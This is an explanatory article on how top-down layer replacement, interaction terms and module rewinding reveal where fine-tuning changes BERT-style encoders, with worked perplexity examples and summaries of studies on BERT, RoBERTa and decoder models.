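# Finding where fine-tuning changes a transformer encoder by restoring its pre-trained layers from the top down

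## Transformer encoders, fine-tuning and the question of where a model changes

A transformer encoder is a neural network that processes a whole piece of text at once and turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Developers usually train an encoder in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains again, much more briefly, on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Fine-tuning normally alters all of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in pre-training. Since an encoder is a stack of layers, one can ask which layers changed. The answer depends a good deal on what "changed" means and how one measures it.

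Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the encoder that most of this research has studied. Attention has since shifted mostly to decoders, the language models that see only the text so far and generate the next token. Encoders are still heavily used, mainly because they take little compute to run. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list among their current uses retrieval (finding the documents that bear on a query), filtering the training data of larger models, and scoring answers for reinforcement learning. They add that fine-tuned encoders often match much larger decoders on well-defined tasks. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, presented ModernBERT, a newer encoder that was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, where BERT's limit was 512. *NeoMME* (2026) places EuroBERT and mmBERT in the same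 newer family, and cites a comparison of encoders and decoders with matched shapes and training data, in which the encoders did better at classification and retrieval and the decoders at generation. Encoders are also used in speech processing. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes wav2vec 2.0 as the most widely used speech encoder today, and *Advancing Speaker-Based Vocal Effort Classification with WavLM and Data Augmentation* (2026) fine-tunes wav2vec 2.0 much as one would fine-tune BERT, with a small classifier on top of the final layer.

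### What a layer does

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, and it represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers. An embedding table supplies the starting vector for each token. Each layer then takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. These vectors are called hidden states. Researchers call the layers nearest the output, for example layers 10 to 12, the last, top or upper layers.

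Each layer follows the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) laid out for the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first of its two steps, self-attention, is the only one in which information passes between tokens. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens in the text, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In an encoder, the average can include tokens to the left and right. The second step, the feed-forward block, applies two linear transformations with a simple nonlinear function between them to each token's vector separately.

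Neither step overwrites what came in. The output of each is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer is the attention step or the feed-forward block, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The "x +" part is the residual connection. Each step computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received, so a good part of what layer 3 contributed may still be present at layer 12. A layer that fine-tuning has hardly touched will also pass on whatever reaches it from below, including changes that began several layers down.

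Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, write the whole of BERT as a chain of functions, which for 12 layers comes to

output = P(B₁₂(B₁₁(… B₁(E(text)) …)))

with E for the embedding table, B₁ to B₁₂ for the layers and P for a final pooling step. Two things follow from the chain. Since fine-tuning leaves the shapes alone, a pre-trained layer 12 fits exactly into the place of a fine-tuned layer 12, and the resulting network will run. But the layers are not on an equal footing. A new B₁₂ changes only the last computation, while a new B₁ changes the input of every layer above it.

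### Masked words and perplexity

BERT's main pre-training task is masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues choose 15% of the tokens at random and train the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They replace a chosen token with a mask token 80% of the time, replace it with a random word 10% of the time ("apple" for "hairy" in their example, "my dog is hairy"), and leave it unchanged the remaining 10%. They vary the replacement because the mask token never appears during fine-tuning, so always using it would make the pre-training input less like the fine-tuning input.

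The MLM head, a small output module on top of the encoder, makes the prediction. It takes the last hidden state at the chosen position, computes a score for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, and turns the scores into probabilities.

Perplexity measures how good those probabilities are. If the head gives the correct words the probabilities p₁ to pN, then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pN) / N )

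If the head gives the correct answers for two masked words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the natural logarithms are −0.693 and −2.079. Their average is −1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four words. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, measured similar values, between 3.68 and 3.99, for BERT-base models on held-out text.

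If the second probability drops to 0.005 and the first stays the same, perplexity rises from 4 to 20. A few confident mistakes can therefore raise perplexity steeply even if the model has not become worse at every word.

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, define a stricter variant, pseudo-perplexity, which masks every token of a text in turn instead of a random sample. They also warn that such scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. BERT and RoBERTa have different vocabularies, so it makes much more sense to compare a fine-tuned BERT's perplexity with that of the BERT it came from than with RoBERTa's.

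### Fine-tuning, and what becomes of the old head

To fine-tune BERT for classification, one replaces the MLM head with a randomly initialized classifier on the last hidden state, then trains the classifier and encoder together. For whole-sentence tasks, the classifier takes only the hidden state of CLS, a special token that BERT adds to the start of every input.

By Radiya-Dixit and Wang's count, a two-way classifier adds only 1,536 weights to BERT's 109 million. Training those alone does not work, so the encoder's weights have to change too. Their fine-tuning runs took between 234 and 36,816 update steps, depending on the task, compared with a million for pre-training.

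This kind of fine-tuning does not use masked-word prediction, so the MLM head keeps its old weights, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. Researchers can then put the head back on the fine-tuned encoder. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* to see how much of the original ability had survived. If perplexity goes up, the new hidden states suit the old head less well than the old ones did. They may have lost information about the missing word, or they may still contain it in a form that the head cannot use.

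Mosbach and colleagues worked with BERT and two encoders derived from it, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but was trained on over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, with larger batches and without next-sentence prediction, a second training task in which BERT had to judge whether one passage really followed another. ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a single set of weights for all of its layers. Its base version applies the same layer twelve times and needs only 12 million parameters, against 108 million for BERT-base by the same count.

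The fine-tuning tasks come mostly from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Also in 2020, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues asked similar questions of BERT alone in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, using a partly different set of tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Study |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether an English sentence is linguistically acceptable | Mosbach and colleagues |
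| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Mosbach and colleagues |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another (about 2,500 training pairs) | Mosbach and colleagues |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (about 392,000 training pairs) | Merchant and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question | both |
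| Dependency parsing | Find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically and the type of relation | Merchant and colleagues |

### Three meanings of "where"

The claim that fine-tuning changed mostly the top of BERT could mean that the weights of the top layers changed most, that the hidden states in those layers did, or that the changes in those layers account for some difference in what the model does. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

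Changes in the weights are the easiest to check, because this only requires comparing two sets of numbers. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that fine-tuned BERT stays very close to its pre-trained weights. The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, was between 0.1 and 3.3 on their scale, while two independent random initialisations would be 17 to 20 apart. Which layers moved further depends on the measure. The deeper layers moved further than the shallow ones by L1 distance but less far by angle, which compares the directions of the two sets of weights and ignores their size.

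To compare hidden states, one runs the same text through both versions of the network and compares the vectors at each layer. The result can differ sharply from the weight comparison. Layer 12's hidden state is B₁₂ applied to layer 11's hidden state, so it will shift if anything below it has shifted, even when B₁₂ is frozen. A large change in a layer's weights can also have little effect on its output. When a weight matrix W becomes W + D, its output for an input x changes by D times x, which can be close to zero even when D is large, if the inputs that actually occur lie in directions that D hardly affects.

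ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning cannot change one layer's weights more than another's. Yet when Mosbach and colleagues tested what the hidden states encode, they found that fine-tuning generally had larger effects in ALBERT's upper half than in its lower half.

Studies commonly find that fine-tuning changes hidden states more in layers nearer the top. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in four large language models. Before such work, according to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers had tested the pattern almost exclusively on BERT and its relatives.

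Whether a layer's change matters is a causal question that can only be answered for a specific behaviour. A change in layer 12 might ruin masked-word prediction without affecting sentiment classification, or the other way round. Some of the clearest evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect comes from recent language models outside the BERT family. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model that reinforcement learning had pushed towards different trade-offs between correct and efficient programs. The weights of the two versions differed by almost the same amount in every layer from the third to the last. But when researchers combined layers from both versions, it made almost no difference which version the first 16 and last 16 layers came from. The middle 32 layers accounted for the entire shift in behaviour, and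 eight of those accounted for roughly half of it.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It compares parameters selected for their influence on the output with random sets of parameters whose weights moved about as far. Training the random sets left the model's predictions almost unchanged. The selected parameters were mostly in the lower layers, but the predictions decoded from the hidden states at each depth changed most in the later layers. So a change can show up most strongly well above the layers where training made it. These results do not show where the important changes are in a fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller network with a different kind of training, but they do mean that a plot of weight distances or hidden-state distances is not enough to locate them.

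Researchers use a different method for each purpose. Similarity measures compare the hidden states that the two versions of a network produce for the same inputs, showing how much each layer's states have changed. Merchant and colleagues caution that these measures can also pick up differences that do not affect what the model does. Probing trains a small classifier on frozen hidden states to test whether some property, such as correct word order, can be read from them. Mosbach (2023), in *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, notes that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Layer replacement restores the pre-trained weights in chosen layers of the fine-tuned network and measures how much of a given behaviour returns.

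## How top-down layer replacement works and what it first showed

Top-down layer replacement restores the last layer of a fine-tuned encoder to its pre-trained version, then the last two layers, then the last three, until the whole stack is pre-trained again. The BERT and RoBERTa experiments described below measure masked-word prediction after each step.

### The procedure

The method needs a pre-trained encoder with its MLM head, the same encoder after fine-tuning, and a text on which to measure perplexity. For an encoder with L layers, the steps are:

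1. Take the task classifier off the fine-tuned encoder, attach the pre-trained MLM head in its place, and measure perplexity.
2. Overwrite the weights of layer L with their pre-trained values and measure again.
3. Leave layer L restored, do the same to layer L−1, and carry on in this way down to layer 1.

The network after k restorations is hybrid model k. Its layers 1 to L−k are fine-tuned and its layers L−k+1 to L are pre-trained. Hybrid 0 is therefore the fine-tuned encoder with the old head on top, and hybrid L has no fine-tuned layers left. If B stands for a pre-trained layer, F for a fine-tuned one, E for the embedding table and H for the MLM head, hybrid model k computes

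H(B_L(… B_(L−k+1)(F_(L−k)(… F_1(E(text)) …)) …))

For BERT-base with its last three layers restored, this comes to

H(B₁₂(B₁₁(B₁₀(F₉(… F₁(E(text)) …)))))

No training is involved. Every layer comes unaltered from one of two existing networks, and only the connection between F₉ and B₁₀ is new, since those two layers have never run together.

Hybrid k is equivalent to running the fine-tuned model up to and including layer L−k, then passing the resulting hidden states through the remaining layers of the pre-trained model.

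The two descriptions give identical numbers, but the second saves some computation because one can store the fine-tuned model's hidden states and reuse them for every hybrid. The whole curve for a 12-layer encoder requires 13 perplexity measurements.

### Reading the curve

The results form a curve, PPL(k), which starts at the perplexity of the fine-tuned model and normally ends at or near that of the pre-trained one. The contribution of step k is

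ln PPL(k−1) − ln PPL(k)

and dividing it by the total, ln PPL(0) − ln PPL(L), gives that step's share of the recovery.

In a hypothetical four-layer encoder, perplexity is 40 after fine-tuning and falls to 15, 11, 10.2 and then 10 as the pre-trained layers are restored one at a time from the top down.

| k | Fine-tuned layers | Pre-trained layers | PPL(k) | Drop in ln PPL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
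| 0 | 1 to 4 | none | 40 | | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 11 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 10.2 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 4 | none | 1 to 4 | 10 | 0.02 | 1% |

The calculation uses logarithms because the logarithm of perplexity is an average over the masked words, and drops in an average can be added up. Using raw perplexity would attribute 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, to the first step, but only because a point counts for less when perplexity is high. The drop from 40 to 15 means that the geometric mean of the correct words' probabilities rose from 1/40 to 1/15.

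Each step is a controlled comparison because consecutive hybrids differ in only one layer. For hybrids 0 and 1, that is layer 4. Both versions of the layer receive the same input from the fine-tuned layers below, and the same head turns their output into predictions. Hybrids 1 and 2 differ only in layer 3, with fine-tuned layers below it and a pre-trained layer 4 above.

A large drop in perplexity at the first step is therefore evidence about the lower layers as well as the last one. In hybrid 1, layers 1 to 3 are still fine-tuned. The pre-trained layer 4 was not trained on their output, yet restoring it lowers perplexity to 15. Layer 4 could not recover information that fine-tuning had erased lower down, so the states leaving layer 3 must still contain much of the information about the missing words, in a form that the pre-trained layer 4 can use.

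Layers 1 to 3 may still have changed a great deal, in ways that don't affect masked-word prediction or that the layers above can compensate for. Some of their changes did affect prediction in this example, since perplexity is still 15 after the first step, compared with 10 for the original model.

A second invented encoder has perplexities of 40, 38, 35, 30 and 10. The total recovery is the same, but 79% of it, measured in log perplexity, comes from restoring layer 1. Restoring layers 2 to 4 helped little while their input still came from the fine-tuned layer 1. A curve like this would be good evidence against the harmful changes being at the top.

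In practice, perplexity may rise at some step if a pre-trained layer works less well with the fine-tuned states than the layer it replaces. That step then has a negative share, and the others add up to more than 100%. Restoring the layers in a different order could also divide the same total differently. A large drop may come from fixing a small number of very bad predictions.

### Why start at the top and keep the old head

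In pre-training, the MLM head learned to work with the output of the pre-trained last layer. Restoring that layer first gives the head the input it was trained on, and each further step extends the pre-trained block downwards. This makes the curve fairly easy to interpret, since it shows how many lower layers can stay fine-tuned before the pre-trained layers above them can no longer finish the task.

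Starting at the bottom would make that question hard to answer, because the old head would keep receiving the output of the fine-tuned last layer until the final step. Fine-tuning has adapted that layer to a classifier, so its output might suit the old head badly even if its input was good. In a 12-layer model, perplexity could stay high through eleven restorations, even if some of those eleven layers had contributed to the damage.

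The head stays fixed so that any difference in perplexity between two hybrids has to come from the encoder. A new head trained for each hybrid might learn to extract the missing word from hidden states that the old head cannot use. Perplexity would then measure how much information the new head can recover, rather than whether the original computation still works.

BERT uses its embedding table twice, once at the bottom to turn word pieces into vectors and once in the MLM head to turn a vector into scores for word pieces. Software often ties the two uses together, so installing the fine-tuned embeddings also changes the head. To stay fixed, the head needs its own copy of the pre-trained table.

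The embeddings also affect the end of the curve. If the researcher restores them along with the layers, hybrid L is the original model, so its perplexity must match the original value exactly, which is a useful check on the code. If the embeddings stay fine-tuned, hybrid L runs the pre-trained layers on slightly altered input, and perplexity may not fully recover. The remaining gap measures the effect of the embedding changes. It should be small after brief fine-tuning on a small dataset, because the embeddings of word pieces that never occur in the training data receive no gradient.

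Mosbach and colleagues do not state whether they restored the embeddings or how they chose the words to mask. Masking a random sample and masking every token in turn give different absolute values, but either can produce a sound curve as long as every hybrid is tested on the same masked words. Otherwise, some of the difference between neighbouring points will come from which words happened to be masked.

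ALBERT's layers share their weights, so overwriting layer 12 would overwrite all the others as well. One could instead apply the fine-tuned weights 12−k times and then the pre-trained weights k times. But every step would then remove the same weight change from a different depth, so the resulting curve could show only where in the computation that change harms masked-word prediction most. Mosbach and colleagues left ALBERT out of their perplexity experiments.

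### First use: fine-tuning runs that failed

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) used the procedure a few months before the study of BERT and RoBERTa, but for a different purpose. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* investigated why fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes fails. Of two runs that differ only in their random seed, one may learn the task while the other does no better than a classifier that always picks the most common label.

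One popular explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do a first task while it trains on a second. Here the first task is masked-word prediction, so perplexity can show whether forgetting has occurred. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT-large on the RTE entailment task. They picked three successful and three failed runs, restored the top k layers for values of k from 0 to 24, and measured perplexity on the test set of WikiText-2, a language-modelling benchmark made from Wikipedia articles.

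Perplexity had risen in both the successful and the failed runs, but far more in the failed ones. In the October 2020 version of *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, the plot for the successful runs has an axis marked from 9 to 27, with a reference line at 9.37. The plot for the failed runs has a logarithmic axis marked from 100 to 100 million. These axis ranges give only a rough idea of the actual values.

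In both groups, restoring around 10 of the 24 layers, or just over 40% of the stack, was often enough to recover the original language-modelling ability. The restored upper layers could therefore work with the output of the roughly 14 lower layers that were still fine-tuned. These results suggest a change a good deal less concentrated than one confined to the last layer or two.

In the failed runs, the loss on the RTE training data stayed close to −ln(1/2), about 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving each of two answers a probability of one half. These models had learned essentially nothing about entailment, yet they had lost far more of their ability to predict masked words than the successful runs had, and the damage was in the top layers. A steep drop in the replacement curve therefore shows where fine-tuning did damage, but it doesn't prove that the same layers learned the new task.

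Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow concluded that the failures were an optimization problem and that the forgetting in the top layers was a side effect of it. Their measurements of the gradients, which determine how each weight is updated, fit this account. In a failed run, the gradients were large only near the top and almost vanished near the bottom. They also saw no clear reason to want a fine-tuned model to keep its ability to predict masked words. This hardly matters for locating changes, because perplexity can be a useful gauge even if nobody needs the ability it measures.

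### BERT and RoBERTa after CoLA and SST-2

Mosbach and colleagues then applied the method to models that had learned their tasks normally. They fine-tuned BERT-base-cased (the version that distinguishes capital letters) and RoBERTa-base on the acceptability task CoLA and the film-review task SST-2.

The training settings were ordinary for the time. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 over the first tenth of training and then stayed there, and each update used a batch of 32 examples. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, on CoLA and for one on SST-2, where further epochs brought no significant improvement. BERT reached 92.4% accuracy on SST-2 and RoBERTa 93.6%. On CoLA they scored 59.5 and 60.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. These runs clearly had not failed in the way some BERT-large runs had.

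Mosbach and colleagues again computed perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set. They fine-tuned and evaluated each model five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. BERT's pre-training data included English Wikipedia, and so, in effect, the test text. The experiment therefore measures how well a model still predicts familiar text, and the results might differ on new text.

The first of two experiments tracked perplexity during fine-tuning. It rose for both models on both tasks, and more with SST-2 than with CoLA. RoBERTa's perplexity jumped much more than BERT's after the first epoch.

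That last comparison is rough because the two models have different vocabularies. The difference after one epoch may well be real, but it would be hard to say how large it is even with the exact values.

The comparison between tasks avoids this problem because it compares BERT with BERT and RoBERTa with RoBERTa. Mosbach and colleagues had predicted the result because fine-tuning on SST-2 had reduced the accuracy of their probes, which suggested to them that it had changed the hidden states more drastically. They took the larger rise in perplexity as confirmation.

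But the two tasks also differ in how much training they involve. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, nearly eight times as many as CoLA's 8,600. At 32 examples per update, one epoch of SST-2 takes roughly 2,100 updates, while three epochs of CoLA take roughly 800. SST-2 may change the encoder more because of what sentiment classification requires, or because the encoder trained on it for longer. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the tasks after equal numbers of updates.

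In the second experiment, the layer replacement, Mosbach and colleagues found that the changes responsible for the increase were in the last layers of both BERT and RoBERTa. They saw no difference between the models fine-tuned on CoLA and those fine-tuned on SST-2.

They published the curves only as plots and didn't say how many layers "the last layers" meant, so readers cannot calculate each layer's share from the text or tell whether most of the recovery came from restoring two layers or five. If the BERT-large result carried over in proportion, recovery would require restoring about five of the 12 layers. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the BERT-large experiment used a different task and learning-rate schedule, and the model has twice as many layers.

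BERT and RoBERTa produced curves of similar shape, even though their perplexities behaved very differently during fine-tuning. This suggests that the location of the damage does not depend heavily on the amount of pre-training text or on next-sentence prediction, since the models differ in both. However, they share the same architecture, and both trained on the new tasks through a classifier on the first token, so the experiment does not show whether the pattern would hold if either of those changed.

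### A larger rise in the same layers

Fine-tuning on SST-2 raised perplexity more than fine-tuning on CoLA, but the replacement experiment showed no difference between the two tasks. The two results are consistent if the rise in perplexity reflects how much damage fine-tuning did and the replacement experiment shows where the damage was.

For example, suppose the invented four-layer encoder's perplexities of 40, 15, 11, 10.2 and 10 came from fine-tuning on SST-2, and that fine-tuning on CoLA raises perplexity only from 10 to 20. If each layer's share of the damage is the same for both tasks, the CoLA curve runs 20, 12.2, 10.5, 10.1, 10. Measured in log perplexity, the total damage is half as large, but layer 4 still accounts for 71% of it and layer 3 for 22%. The two curves start at 40 and 20, and after two restorations they are at 11 and 10.5.

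The tasks' replacement curves could not have been identical throughout, at least if both experiments used the same trained models. Hybrid 0 is the fine-tuned encoder with the old head, which the first experiment also measured at the end of training. A gap between the tasks at that point must also appear at the left edge of the replacement curves.

"No difference" can still mean more than one thing. The tasks might have the same shares throughout, as in the example, or SST-2 might do additional damage only in the last layer, so that the curves meet as soon as that layer is restored. If the SST-2 curve ran 40, 12.2, 10.5, 10.1, 10, with every value after the first equal to CoLA's, layer 4 would have 86% of the SST-2 damage and 71% of the CoLA damage. In both cases the damage is concentrated near the top, and the two would look much alike on a linear axis that reaches 40. The exact values would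 show which is closer to the truth.

Small differences in the lower layers are also easy to overlook in such a plot. If the baseline perplexity is 10, a model at 11 is 10% above it and a model at 10.5 is 5% above it, so the first has about twice as much damage left in logarithmic terms. But that half-point difference is hard to see when perplexity starts at 40. The evidence that the tasks behave alike is therefore stronger for the large effect at the top than for any remaining effect in the lower layers.

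Mosbach restated both results unchanged in the 2023 thesis, under the heading that fine-tuning mostly affects the upper layers. The replacement experiment supports that claim fairly directly for masked-word prediction in these two encoders. Mosbach and colleagues were more cautious about linguistic knowledge, writing that their perplexity analysis cannot show whether the new top layers encode it better or worse.

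## How swap order and the layers below affect the result

Top-down replacement tests each layer in only one setting, with fine-tuned layers below and pre-trained layers above. The same layer might account for far more or far less of the damage in another setting.

### Two scores for the same layers

An example with invented values and an encoder split into just two parts is enough to show the problem. Let y(lower, upper) be the log-perplexity with the old MLM head attached, where each part is either pre-trained (P) or fine-tuned (F).

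| Lower part | Upper part | y | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| F | P | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| P | F | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| F | F | 3.7 | 40.4 |

Restoring the upper part first takes the model from y(F, F) to y(F, P) and lowers log-perplexity by 1.3. Restoring the lower part afterwards removes the last 0.1. Restoring the lower part first takes the model to y(P, F) instead and lowers log-perplexity by 1.2, leaving a drop of only 0.2 for the upper part. The upper part's share of the total drop is therefore 93% in one order and 14% in the other, for the same two networks and the same text.

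The reason becomes clear from what each part does on its own, with the other part pre-trained:

upper part alone: y(P, F) − y(P, P) = 0.2

lower part alone: y(F, P) − y(P, P) = 0.1

These add up to 0.3, but fine-tuning both parts raises log-perplexity by 1.4. The remainder is the interaction term:

I = [y(F, F) − y(P, P)] − [y(P, F) − y(P, P)] − [y(F, P) − y(P, P)]

= y(F, F) − y(F, P) − y(P, F) + y(P, P)

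= 3.7 − 2.4 − 2.5 + 2.3 = 1.1

This 1.1 arises only when both parts are fine-tuned, so restoring either one removes all of it. We therefore attribute the whole interaction to the part restored first, in addition to its own damage (0.2 + 1.1 for the upper part), and attribute to the second part only its own damage.

Such a term could arise if fine-tuning makes the lower layers add a new component to the hidden states, in a direction that the pre-trained upper layers ignore. The fine-tuned upper layers amplify this component because it helps the classifier, and it then drowns out the values that the MLM head uses. The fine-tuned upper layers do little harm on top of pre-trained lower layers, because the component never appears, and the component has no effect when the upper layers are pre-trained, because they ignore it. The damage therefore requires both fine-tuned halves, and there is no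 correct way to assign it to one of them.

One can still divide the combined effect by convention. Averaging over the two orders gives the upper part 0.75 and the lower part 0.65. These averages are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For 12 separate layers, the method averages over 479 million orders, but these involve only 4,096 different hybrid models, so the calculation is feasible for a small encoder. It splits each interaction evenly among the layers involved, but this does not show where in the encoder the effect arose.

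Interactions can also be negative. If the four values were 2.3, 2.9, 3.0 and 2.6, in the same order as in the table, I would be −1.0. Both mixed networks would be worse than either original network, because each half works best with the half it was trained with. Top-down replacement would first raise log perplexity from 2.6 to 2.9, then lower it to 2.3.

The size of the interaction term also depends on the scale. Suppose one part raises perplexity from 10 to 11, the other raises it from 10 to 12, and both together raise it to 13.2. The interaction is zero in log perplexity, because 1.1 times 1.2 is 1.32. In raw perplexity it is 0.2, because the combined increase is 3.2 and the separate increases add up to 3.

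For each cut that divides the encoder in two, a top-down curve gives y(F, F), y(F, P) and y(P, P), but not y(P, F). The BERT and RoBERTa curves therefore do not show whether the fine-tuned last layers would cause the same damage on top of pre-trained lower layers. Measuring that requires one more hybrid model per cut.

### Late layers tested on two upstream states

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations of lower and upper parts on decoder language models. The lower part supplies the upstream state, which is the hidden state a layer receives from the layers below it. The upper part, or late stack, begins at about 60% of the model's depth. All four combinations use the same output head, much as the BERT experiments keep the MLM head fixed.

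The measurement starts from one prompt given to a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned descendant, and finds the first position where they would choose different tokens. Y is the score of the fine-tuned model's token minus the score of the pre-trained model's token. These scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. A higher Y means behaviour closer to that of the fine-tuned model. Installing the fine-tuned late stack has two effects, one for each upstream state:

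on pre-trained states: Y(P, F) − Y(P, P)

on fine-tuned states: Y(F, F) − Y(F, P)

The second minus the first is the interaction term again, with Y in place of log-perplexity.

Across five pairs of pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, installing the fine-tuned late stack had an average effect of +0.76 logits on pre-trained states and +2.44 on fine-tuned ones. About two thirds of its effect on fine-tuned states therefore depended on fine-tuning in the lower layers. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, was positive in all five pairs and ranged from +1.25 for Llama 3.1 to +2.53 for Mistral. Installing the fine-tuned late stack made the fine-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on pre-trained states and 51% on fine-tuned ones.

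A large effect does not have to depend on the lower layers, though. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics, the late stack's effect on math prompts is +3.43 logits when it runs on pre-trained states and +3.28 when it runs on its own fine-tuned states, a difference indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who tested only fine-tuned upstream states would find a strong late effect in both OpenMath2 and the instruction-tuned models, but could not tell that OpenMath2's late stack works about equally well on either set of lower layers, while those of the instruction-tuned models mostly need their own.

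Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled comparison with two sets of adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen network). Both sets were trained on the same questions and target responses, in four formats that included plain text and JSON. The prompt specified the format in ordinary words for one set and with an arbitrary code that the model had to learn for the other. Both sets complied at least 99.8% of the time, but the interaction was higher with the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference had the same sign in all six paired runs. Models can therefore behave in almost the same way but divide the computation differently between lower and upper layers.

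The interaction also depends on where the network is cut. On a fixed set of cases, it averaged +1.67 with the cut at 40% depth, +1.80 at 50% and +0.84 at 90%. With only the final layer swapped, it averaged +0.34 and was still positive in every pair. If encoders behaved similarly, the state of the layers below would affect the first step of a top-down curve the least. That similarity is uncertain, because these measurements come from large decoders and concern new behaviour, whereas the BERT experiments measured the loss of old behaviour.

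A mixed network might also fail because fine-tuning rotated all the hidden states together, so that they carry the same information along different axes and the other model's late layers process them incorrectly. Zhou tested this by fitting a rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The interaction was +1.61 before the correction and +1.62 after it, which rules out a single global rotation as the explanation, although more complicated mismatches remain possible.

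The test selects cases where the interaction should be largest. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was only 56% as large as at the first one. The test also covers only single tokens, so it doesn't show how a mixed model would write a whole answer. Zhou still offers practical advice, which is that anyone who attributes a change to late layers should report the effect of swapping them on both upstream states. This is easy to do because the pre-trained and fine-tuned models already supply two of the four values, and a top-down curve supplies a third.

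### Rewinding one module at a time

Other researchers avoid the question of order by restoring only one module at a time. In this method, called rewinding, they set one module back to its weights from an earlier point in training, leave the others as trained, and measure the result. Then they put the trained weights back and move on to the next module.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this with networks trained from random initial weights. Some modules were critical, meaning that performance dropped sharply after rewinding, while others could go back to their random starting values with hardly any drop. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) repeated the test on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They rewound each convolution (a layer that applies the same small filter across the image) separately,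 rather than rewinding whole blocks as the earlier experiment had. Rewinding most modules had little effect, but rewinding one convolution in the second stage raised the training error markedly. A different initialisation method and a different optimiser gave a similar pattern.

How far a module's weights moved during training did not distinguish critical modules from the rest. Chatterji and colleagues measured this distance with the operator norm, the largest factor by which the weight change can stretch any input. They report that Zhang's group had no more success with two other norms.

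Rewinding all the way is a blunt test, because a module may tolerate going 90% of the way back and fail at 100%. Chatterji and colleagues therefore defined a graded measure. Let θ⁰ be a module's initial weights and θᶠ its final ones, and let

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

so that α = 1 is the trained module and α = 0 the fully rewound one. Add random noise of standard deviation σ to θ(α). The module's criticality is the smallest value of

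α² ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

for which the network's average training error stays below a chosen limit, with α and σ both between 0 and 1. A module scores low if it can go most of the way back and still tolerate a lot of noise. Take two invented modules that both moved a distance of 2. If the first can go back to α = 0.1 with noise of 0.5, its criticality is 0.01 × 4 / 0.25 = 0.16. If the second cannot go below α = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only 0.1, its criticality is 0.81 × 4 / 0.01 = 324.

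For a fine-tuned network, the natural starting point is the pre-trained weights, so rewinding a layer means replacing it with its pre-trained version. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied this test to networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The pattern resembled the one for ordinary training, except that the final classifier had become critical, as expected, since a classifier for everyday objects is of no use for diagnosing lungs. On the graded measure, modules became more critical towards the output, although the first convolution was also critical.

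The BERT experiments discard the classifier before measuring anything, so they have no counterpart to the classifier result. Rewinding is usually scored on the new task and so shows which changes that task needs, while perplexity with the old head shows which changes harm the old task. These can be different changes, as the failed BERT-large runs showed.

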